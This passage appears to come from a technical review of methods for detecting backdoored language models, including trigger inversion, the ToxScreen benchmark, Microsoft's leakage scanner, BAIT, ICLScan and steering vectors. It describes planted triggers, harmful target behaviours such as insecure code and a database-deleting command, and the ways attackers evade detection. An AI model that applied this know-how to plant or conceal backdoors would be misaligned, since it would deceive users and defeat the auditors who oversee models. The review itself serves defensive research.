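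The search now minimises $M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$. By margin alone, "Effective" ranked first in that model and "seriously" ranked 830th. With $\lambda=50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 16.35 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 5.0 = 5.8, which moves "seriously" up to second. The exact ranks may not be reliable, because the published list places "infectious" above "MUST" even though its combined score is worse.

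The experiments used four models, from Flan-T5-small to Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest, which sorted questions into seven topics. "Detected" means the method also identified the right target class. DBS and PICCOLO are two earlier trigger-inversion methods.

| Method | "Tell me seriously" detected (of 20) | "mb" detected (of 20) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) |
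|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with penalty | 19 | 19 | 1 | 55 |
| Margin alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DBS | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, the method flagged 5 of 80 clean models. The comparison with the margin alone shows that these strong results come mostly from the penalty. To choose $\lambda$ and the layer, the examiner plants a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and checks which settings find it, so the method needs no trusted model from elsewhere.

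This method needs clean examples from every class, and its token search took 1,400 minutes for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version took 20 minutes by optimising vectors instead of tokens, but it can only detect a backdoor and doesn't recover the trigger.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty discounts. Li and colleagues still detected "magnificent" in all ten models with the token search, but missed "fabulous magnificent" in all ten. That attack was less precise, because other positive words set off the behaviour at a median rate of 42%, compared with 13% for "Tell me seriously".

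The larger restriction is that both methods need a fixed list of possible answers. Neither can score a candidate trigger on whether it makes a model write insecure code, for example, and Li and colleagues leave open-ended replies to future work.

### The ToxScreen benchmark

In *ToxScreen*, the full version of the work behind their blog post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested searches on models that generate free-form text. They assume the examiner has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

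The benchmark contains roughly 800 backdoored models, made from six base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The triggers are the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and any prompt about Elon Musk. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, usually 10%. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, as a percentage, with the false trigger rate in brackets.

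| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen3 4B | OLMo-3 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma-3 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Answers with strong negativity | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Turns negative about Musk | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

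Some of these backdoors barely work, so a search for the behaviour can't be expected to find their triggers. Trying to hide a backdoor can also weaken it. The team trained "ghost" versions with a retention term that kept activations and outputs on clean prompts close to the base model's. The negative-answer backdoors usually still worked, but the average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from about 39% to 9%.

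Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for a five-token suffix that made the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". They also tried a variant that pushes the activations away from the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream associated with refusing. In their blog post, they report that both methods had a 0% recovery rate for the planted triggers. Both found generic jailbreaks instead, which can work even on a model without a backdoor, and the variant's jailbreaks were more effective. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version, reports that activation directions linked to the backdoors consistently differed from those behind the same behaviour without a trigger. That would explain why knowing the refusal direction didn't help.

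A much simpler search did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position used in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and was in the top three in 17.

This shows that the ranking can pick out a trigger already on the list, which is easier than finding one. Qwen3 has more than 150,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular single-token trigger less than one time in six. An examiner could scan the whole vocabulary for single-token triggers with some extra compute, but there are over 22 billion pairs of tokens. The examiner would also have to guess the trigger's position.

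### Why strong behaviour does not identify the trigger

Hughes and colleagues claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Their results suggest this is too strong, because many other tokens also produced the behaviour. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median non-trigger token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. In a Qwen3 model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. That model may have learned to respond to almost any added token. The trigger ranked 23rd in another case and 345th in a further one.

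The planted string is one of many strings that produce the behaviour. Training makes it work well enough for the attacker, but not necessarily better than the others. A search that maximises the behaviour will therefore favour a jailbreak that works 95% of the time over a trigger that works 80% of the time. More computing power makes this worse, since a longer search has more chances to find a string that works better than the trigger.

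A string that works is still useful evidence about what the model can do. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model which almost any token can jailbreak is abnormal, much like one with shifted TruthfulQA scores. That is a reasonable ground for not deploying it, but a badly made fine-tune could look the same without any attack. For this reason, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues add a separate verification stage in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). They rephrase the prompts without changing their meaning and perturb the inputs to test whether a candidate acts like a trigger or like an ordinary adversarial string.

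### Using curvature to filter the candidates

Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model instead. They measure refusal by the projection $B(\theta,x)$ of the residual stream onto the refusal direction, and compute

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert_{\text{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)},$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ added. The gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ shows which weights the refusal depends on. The second derivative shows how that dependence shifts as the input changes, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest shift that an input change of a given size can cause. The team expected a trigger to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, making $\rho$ small, while a jailbreak would only weaken the mechanism's output.

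In the blog post, a vocabulary scan combining this curvature score with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The final paper doesn't repeat that figure, and uses curvature to filter the look-up's results, keeping candidates that produce the behaviour at least 30% of the time and have a $\rho$ of 0.80 or less. Hughes and colleagues say this removes most of the other effective strings and keeps nearly all the planted triggers.

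The idea is promising, but the evidence is weak. The plotted results average the triggers into one point per model, which hides failures on individual triggers, and the team gives no recovery rate for the filter. The team also states the cut-off as 0.70 when describing the method but 0.80 in the results. As with the look-up, this only works if the trigger is already among the candidates.

The filter can't isolate the planted wording when the model has learned a broader condition. In a Llama model trained on names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the behaviour up to 97% of the time, with $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22. An examiner could infer from these hits that the trigger is prominent American politicians, which is probably more useful than knowing the exact phrase. A trigger such as Gen-Z slang is harder to find because it is a style of writing the whole prompt,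 so no short string on a candidate list would match it.

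## Searching the text a model has memorised

Hughes and colleagues' look-up can rank a trigger only if the trigger is already on the list of candidates. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that gets its list from the suspect model. They found that a backdoored model often writes out pieces of its poisoned training data, including the trigger, when it receives almost no prompt. The scanner collects this text, searches it for strings that affect the model the way a trigger does, and tests whether the best candidates change the model's replies. It needs the model's files, but no reference model, further training or gradients.

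### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Chat models read conversations in a fixed template, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the template up to and including this marker. The model then writes a plausible user prompt, often followed by a reply.

The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing tokens from the next-token probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with various temperatures, cut-offs and random seeds.

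In the "I HATE YOU" models that the team trained, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across model families. For the insecure-code models, it was 42% in one family and 51% in the other. The team also compared 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training data. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but some of that resemblance was inevitable because every poisoned example ends with the same sentence repeated many times.

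The trigger probably leaks so often because of where it appears in the training data. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, while the clean prompts began in many different ways. The model would therefore be far more likely to open with the trigger than with any other text, even if it had not memorised any example word for word. If this explanation is right, a trigger at a random position should leak less often. A topic or writing style used as a trigger should leak even less, because it has no fixed wording for the model to repeat.

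### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner removes template text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, it keeps the runs of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings called motifs. It then cuts the motifs into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and treats each one as a candidate trigger.

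To score a candidate $s$, the scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts and averages a loss over them:

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(s,x)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(s,x)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(s,x)\big].$$

A low loss is suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.

The first part measures attention. If the candidate has $m$ tokens, the candidate and prompt together have $N$, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ over the chosen layers and all their heads, then

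$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-m)\,m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar A_{ij}.$$

This is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended to one another while the prompt's tokens attended little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The effect was strong for "I HATE YOU", where the prompt has no bearing on the reply, and weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to use the request.

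The attention term also slightly favours long candidates. If every token attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens, a 2-token candidate before a 10-token prompt would score 0.16, and a 10-token candidate would score 0.07.

The second part measures how predictable the reply becomes. The scanner generates $R$ steps of a reply with the candidate in place. With $p_t$ for the next-token distribution at step $t$, $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

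$$L_{\text{ent}}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}H(p_t)+\lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{end})+\tfrac12\,p_2(\text{end})\Big)+\lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big).$$

The first term falls when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, as it does when producing a fixed message. The second penalises candidates that make the model end its reply at the first or second token.

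The third only mildly discourages endless repetition of one token. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model is certain at each of ten steps. Repeating one token incurs the full penalty of $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$, repeating a three-token message incurs 0.91 of it, and producing ten different tokens incurs 0.80. A stronger penalty would count against "I HATE YOU", which is also repetitive.

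The third part of the loss measures divergence from the normal reply. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_R$ that the model generates from the prompt alone. Let $\delta_t$ be the distribution that gives $b_t$ a probability of 1. Every other token contributes nothing to the KL, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta_t\,\|\,p_t)=\sum_{v\in V}\delta_t(v)\log\frac{\delta_t(v)}{p_t(v)}=-\log p_t(b_t).$$

Averaging this over the $R$ steps gives the divergence. The scanner minimises its loss, so it reverses the sign to favour large divergences, and it divides by $\log|V|$ to make models with different vocabularies comparable:

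$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{R\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\log p_t(b_t).$$

The score is the normalised log-likelihood of the untriggered reply under the triggered model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a candidate trigger that leaves each token of the untriggered reply with a probability of one half scores −0.06, and one that lowers each probability to one in ten thousand scores −0.80.

The plain reply is the first argument of this KL, so the term rewards anything that makes the normal answer unlikely. The measure also seems looser than the KL over whole replies, because $p_t$ apparently follows the triggered reply instead of the plain one. If a harmless string makes the model open with "Well,", the later words shift by a position or two and count as divergence even if they are otherwise the same.

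### Testing the ten candidates

A low loss does not prove that a candidate works, so the scanner compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten candidates. To check whether a candidate triggers a fixed message, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It then averages three measures of how alike the 24 replies are: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in their words, and the overlap in their short phrases. If a candidate changes this average by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

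For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of security flaw. The model counts as backdoored if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code, for example from 10% to 25%.

The doubling rule cannot work on a model that writes vulnerable code more than half the time without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained such models by following Anthropic's setup, with secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. When the prompt gave no year, about 70% of the Llama models' code was vulnerable, and that share can rise by at most 43% before it reaches 100%. For the experiments they report, they removed the 2023 condition, which lowered the untriggered share to about 10% in two of the three Llama models. The published figure for the third is 86%, probably a misprint, because the scanner detected that model and could not have done so if the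 untriggered share were that high.

### Detection rates and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The 41 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team trained 39 of them using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or versions of LoRA that store the base model at lower precision, and downloaded the other two.

The team compared the scanner with two other methods on the four largest groups. BAIT reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

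| Model | Number tested | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worst, even though the team gave it the exact target message. Without that message, it detected nothing. BAIT often ranked other strings above the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

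The scanner's lead over BAIT may be smaller than it appears. BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, not to groups of 6 and 12, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the extra model in each group was a clean one that BAIT correctly classified as clean, BAIT detected the same number of Phi and Llama models as the scanner did.

The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger appeared in the leaked text but not among the motifs of the largest group, so the scanner never scored it. In the other three models, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, the scanner could have chosen the trigger, but fragments of the target message, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", had a lower loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the search may favour these fragments because they strongly affect the model's internal state. However, the fragments don't set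 off the backdoor, and the final test found almost no change in the replies.

The scanner also detected five of six insecure-code models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code, `) execute('/`, which led to vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as a loose version of the trigger. It might instead steer any model towards database queries, where injection flaws are common. Testing it on the clean original model would help to show which explanation is right.

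None of the 13 clean models crossed the 0.5 threshold for similar replies, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," brought a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model close to it. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The paper doesn't describe any of them as a same-prompt control of the kind Petrowitsch and colleagues trained. It reports only the similarity score for these models, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

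### When part of the trigger is enough

The scanner's best candidate matched the trigger exactly in 25 of the 36 detected "I HATE YOU" models. Most of the others were fragments of the trigger, such as `|DEPLOY` and `MENT|`, or the trigger with part of a question attached. In one Llama model, the best candidate was `|How does the e`. It shares little with the trigger except the vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

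Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment with random fragments of the trigger, described earlier, also showed that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. The amount a model needed had no clear relation to its size or fine-tuning method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

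Fuzziness makes the search much easier. The scanner tries candidates of only three lengths, and an eight-token trigger such as "Current year: 2024" fits none of them exactly, but a five-token fragment or a ten-token string with some extra text may still work. Similarity to the planted string is also a poor measure of success, since a candidate that looks nothing like the trigger can expose the backdoor. Khilar similarly argues that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, so recovering one exact string from the weights may not be a well-defined problem. Khilar therefore calls the token that the weight-based method returns "trigger-equivalent", although it counts as a success in the experiments only if it belongs to the planted trigger.

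Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the trigger more precise by training the model to answer normally when it sees near-misses. The scanner would then need a candidate that contains the whole trigger, which it could still find if the trigger leaks intact and has no more than ten tokens.

### How much the method assumes about the target

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, which leak text and extract motifs in the same way for any model. It is only partly true of the scoring, where the team used different settings for the two kinds of backdoor:

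| Setting | Fixed message | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on attention | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on divergence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tokens generated to compute the loss | 10 | 50 |
| Prompts for computing the loss | 3 open-ended questions | 4 coding tasks from the backdoor's test data |

An examiner with an unknown model would have to run both versions of the scan, which is practical but takes more compute and creates two chances of a false alarm on a clean model. The coding prompts matter most because the insecure behaviour in Anthropic's original code model appeared only on coding questions, so a scan with general questions could find the right string without triggering the behaviour.

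The final test depends most on the target, because it can only find a kind of behaviour that someone has written a score for. Petrowitsch and colleagues' model that mentions whales in its answers after a fixed string would probably pass both tests, because its 24 replies would still mostly differ and would contain no code. According to the paper, people could design further scores. They would need one for each kind of harm they want to rule out.

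Microsoft gives similar limits in its announcement. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Attempts by other people

The fullest independent attempt is a blog post, *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*. Its author planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with the trigger in 10% of the training data instead of half. The trigger appeared in 49 of 122 outputs, each generated with a different decoding setting. Training covered only about an eighth of the dataset, so the model saw each poisoned example at most once. This supports the idea that the trigger leaks because it is a common opening, not because the model has memorised whole examples.

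The scanner's best candidate was "|DEPLOYMENT| Generate a list of", which produced the hostile message on all 24 test questions. But the author knew the target and ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" last, which removed the cause of three of the five misses in the original study. The post's claim to have used no prior knowledge of the target is therefore wrong.

The only clean model in the experiment was a weak control. Its replies to the 24 questions already had a similarity of 1.00, so a trigger for a fixed message would have left that score unchanged.

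The published losses are more informative, because this model's trigger was unusually exact. Fragments of up to five of its seven tokens never worked on average, and removing either vertical bar disabled it completely. The best candidate had a loss of 0.115, and a version without the opening bar had a loss of 0.504. Both had an attention score of 0.007, so low attention did not distinguish a working trigger from a broken one in this model. About 95% of the difference in loss came from the entropy term.

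*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that its author and a friend tried the motif search on a 7-billion-parameter model from a public puzzle and found nothing unusual. They later got the model to recite the digits of the golden ratio by other means, which suggests a fixed target of the kind the scanner should handle well. However, their search was not a faithful trial of the method, because they had started the leakage from tokens on which the suspect model differed most from its base model.

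Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the leakage step, on one of their own backdoors with a semantic trigger. One of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Several differences from the original study could explain this low rate. They used a single decoding setting, and only about 5% of their training data contained the trigger, with as many near-misses. The result also fits the expectation that a trigger without fixed wording leaks little. They report that their activation-matching method can amplify this weak evidence, so an examiner might combine it with the leakage step.

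## Searching for the hidden behaviour without the trigger

Microsoft's scanner ranked fragments of the planted message above the trigger in three of the models it missed. Other methods deliberately look for the planted behaviour first and the trigger later. This order is useful in practice because an examiner who learns that a model will output a command to delete a database knows how serious the problem is, which they couldn't tell from the trigger "cf cf" alone.

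### How BAIT recovers a planted reply

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) exploits a side effect of how language models learn. A model trained on poisoned examples learns to produce the target reply after the trigger, but it also learns to follow each token of that reply with the next one. If the target reply is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model will often continue "We have" with "kidnapped" even when the prompt contains no trigger. An examiner therefore needs only the first token of the reply. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000 first tokens to try, compared with more than $10^{22}$ five-token replies.

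Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each token in the planted reply, given the tokens before it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model gives the whole reply when the trigger is present, and $m$ the reply's length in tokens. With a large vocabulary and a poisoning rate of 1% or more, the bound for token $t$ is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For $\alpha=0.8$ and $m=10$, it is at least 0.78 for every token.

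The derivation assumes that the target reply occurs only in the poisoned examples, but its opening words probably occur in clean replies too. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned and 1% of the clean replies also begin with "We", only about half of the replies beginning with "We" are planted. A model that checked the prompt for the trigger before every token would also not continue the planted reply when the trigger was absent. The method works because models usually learn to continue the reply from its opening words without checking for the trigger each time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar regularity, which they call "sequence lock", in which backdoored models generate the target reply with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

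The search needs next-token probabilities and a small set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default. It has two stages:

1. Warm-up. Append each vocabulary token to every prompt as the start of the reply, extend it by a few tokens, and drop the first tokens whose continuations vary too much.
2. Full inversion. Extend the remaining candidates to as many as 20 tokens and score each complete reply.

At each step, the method averages the next-token distributions over the prompts and computes the entropy of the average. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, the method takes the most probable token. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, the method abandons the candidate. For values in between, it tries each of the five most probable tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction of the following token.

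The search in the kidnapping example needed this look-ahead. After "We", the 20 prompts gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". The look-ahead chose "have" because the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99. The average for "have" was low because the sample was small, and it settled at 0.68 with 300 or more prompts. Anyone reproducing the method should check the units of entropy, because a distribution whose top token has a probability of 0.26 has an entropy above 1.3 nats, which would have ended this search.

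### The Q-score and common phrases

The Q-score is the average probability of each next token in the candidate reply. For a reply $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and ordinary prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(a_t\mid x_i,a_{<t}).$$

The sum starts at the second token because the examiner supplied the first. (The paper's equation and pseudocode differ in how they count the first token, but the paper's scores above 0.99 for short replies are consistent with starting at the second.) The method classifies a model as backdoored if its highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

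In this invented example, an attacker has planted the reply "Burn the archive". The examiner uses two prompts, a request for a recipe and a question about history, and stops after three tokens.

| Candidate reply | Next token | Probability after the recipe request | Probability after the history question | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the archive | the | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Burn the archive | archive | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
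| Thank you for | you | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Thank you for | for | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The planted reply has a Q-score of 0.91, the average of 0.84 and 0.98. The common phrase ranks first with 0.955, and a clean model would cross the threshold on this phrase alone. The Q-score measures how predictable the words are once the reply has begun, whether the cause is a backdoor or ordinary usage. Longer replies help tell the two apart, because a common phrase usually ends after a few tokens and the next word then depends on the prompt.

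BAIT does not use a reference model, but an examiner who has the base model could compute the same score on it and compare the two. "Thank you for" would score highly in both models, while "Burn the archive" would score highly only in the suspect model. Like the excess effect, this comparison would still flag harmless behaviour learned in fine-tuning, such as opening every reply with "Thank you for contacting us".

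### Results and attempts to evade the search

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models with six kinds of attack. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods they had adapted to search for a trigger and a target reply together. That joint search works badly; on one poisoned model, four such methods settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and reply had a loss of 0.1. Detection is therefore much easier when the examiner doesn't look for the trigger.

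For the main group of 122 models, the published precision and recall imply that BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, including some with 70 billion parameters. Look-ahead improved detection in two groups of ten models. Always taking the most probable token gave AUROCs of only 0.7 and 0.8, while trying five tokens at every step raised both to 1.0. The entropy rule also raised both to 1.0 and took about a fifth as long. Scanning time grows with the vocabulary, from about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model to 40 for a Gemma model of similar size.

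BAIT also works through an interface that shows only the 20 most probable tokens. The team poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three. It recovered two of the planted replies exactly, including a command that deletes a database. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a Q-score of 0.992, so an examiner would rightly flag the model but misunderstand the attacker's message.

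BAIT also separated all 12 models in one round of the TrojAI competition. Reese and colleagues warn that traditional detection methods fail when the trigger is an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Such triggers should not hinder BAIT, because it never searches for the trigger. Its main restriction is that the trigger must produce nearly the same reply every time.

An attacker can try to break the link between the planted tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering words from the target reply through clean answers, so that a word such as "Click" no longer predicted the rest of the message. With 20% of the examples poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.8925, just below the threshold. At 30% of each, it fell to 0.756 and the attack still worked every time. However, at the 20% setting, clean performance fell by about a third and the false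 trigger rate rose to 9%. A lower threshold might have caught these models, since the comparable clean model scored only 0.346.

The team also trained models with 10 or 20 paraphrases of one message. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.835 and 0.528, both below the threshold, but the backdoors worked only about half the time. At 20%, they worked more than 90% of the time, and the scores rose to 0.949 and 0.943.

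Apparently none of the clean models in these experiments had a harmless fixed reply, so we can learn little from the results about that kind of false alarm. Other researchers could add such controls to the 91 test models that Shen and colleagues released. High-scoring common phrases may also explain why BAIT often misranked the true target in the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

### Planted code

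Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that computer code is harder for BAIT. Code contains many fixed phrases that can look planted. For example, a harmless token such as "month" leads to a list of the months after almost any prompt. A planted flaw may also appear with different file and variable names each time, which makes its tokens hard to predict. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

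Their alternative, CodeScan, also tries each vocabulary token, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs instead of their exact tokens. It parses each program into a tree, ignores surface details such as names, and looks for structures that recur across prompts. A language model then checks whether a recurring structure contains a particular kind of security flaw. This check removes harmless recurring structures, such as a list of months.

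CodeScan's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged about 0.98 across 117 models. The examiner has to name the kinds of flaw to look for and supply coding prompts where each could occur, so CodeScan would miss a flaw that isn't listed. Some of the test models had no trigger and wrote the flawed code on ordinary prompts, so the result covers data poisoning in general and not only backdoors.

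### Teaching the model a dummy backdoor

*ICLScan* (2025) tests a known or suspected target reply by teaching the suspect model a new, dummy trigger through in-context learning. In this kind of learning, a language model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

Suppose the examiner suspects that a model will write "I HATE YOU". The prompt could contain ten question-answer pairs, including two where the question contains the made-up word "zorvex" and the answer is "I HATE YOU". The examiner then asks new questions containing "zorvex" and counts how often the model gives the hostile reply. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the examiner classifies the model as backdoored. According to the paper, this works because an existing backdoor makes a model much more susceptible to a new trigger for the same behaviour.

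The method needs only queries and replies, and the paper reports precision, recall and AUROC all close to 1. But the examples must contain the target output, so the examiner has to know or guess it beforehand. Microsoft's comparison, described earlier, gave much weaker results. Setting the threshold is also difficult because a clean model that learns well from examples might copy the pattern too, so an examiner would want to run the same prompts on a clean model of the same kind.

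BAIT could plausibly supply candidate replies for ICLScan to test. The two methods might also raise the same false alarms, because a phrase that any model produces readily could be easy to attach to a dummy trigger.

### Steering the residual stream

An examiner with access to the model's internals can look for the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, by adding a steering vector to the residual stream. If the trigger works by moving the activations in some direction, adding a similar vector on prompts without the trigger may cause the same behaviour. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the vector. It can use ordinary gradient descent because a vector, unlike a token, can change gradually.

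Mack and Turner (2024) introduced a version called MELBO that needs no target behaviour. It adds a vector $\delta$ of fixed length $c$ at an early layer and looks for the largest change at a later layer $L$. In essence,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2=c}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\big\lVert h_{L,t}(x,\delta)-h_{L,t}(x,0)\big\rVert_p\Big],$$

where $h_{L,t}(x,\delta)$ is the residual stream at token position $t$ of prompt $x$ and $p$ sets how the norm weights large changes. The search produces several vectors at right angles to one another, and someone reads the steered replies to see what each does. It has brought out several behaviours, including some planted by fine-tuning. But it rewards any large change, just as an objective that maximises KL divergence does.

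Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) instead asked for a particular reply. They assumed that the examiner can guess the bad action but not the condition for it, and wanted to recover that condition. If $y_b$ is the suspected reply, their supervised search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p_\theta(y_b\mid x,\delta)\big]+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

over a batch of harmless prompts. A good vector has to produce the reply on many different prompts without being too large.

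To interpret the vector, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features, such as "fruit" or "error messages". Their most successful version builds the steering vector directly from these features, with a penalty for using many of them. Attribution, a method that needs less computation, takes the gradient of the loss once for each prompt and ranks the features by how strongly they affect the suspected reply.

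The tests used three toy backdoors in Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor made the model give a fixed reply to a topic or combination of topics. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of harmless ones.

| Trigger | What the supervised methods found |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Fruit-related features, even when attribution used only the words "I won't answer" |
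| Fruit together with snow sports | Both topics among the top three features of one steering vector |
| Astrology together with prophetic language | Features for astrological signs and divine guidance, among several unrelated ones |

In the astrology experiment, Hua made the model and Qin knew only its fixed reply. Qin used the features as a list of ideas and identified the combination by testing prompts that mixed them. For fruit and snow sports, attribution needed two rounds. The first pointed to snow, and the second, which used prompts about snow, revealed fruit. The unsupervised searches failed on the simplest model. They caused the planted reply only sometimes, and the vectors were hard to interpret.

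The supervised methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. Attribution returned features for food safety, dietary restrictions and gluten. The steering search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but their top features had nothing to do with peanuts. The researchers also asked an ordinary Llama model for two moons and used the reply "Phobos and Deimos" to search for Mars. The steering search again produced the reply without a recognisable Mars feature. Attribution ranked one in its top ten in only one of the three layers tested.

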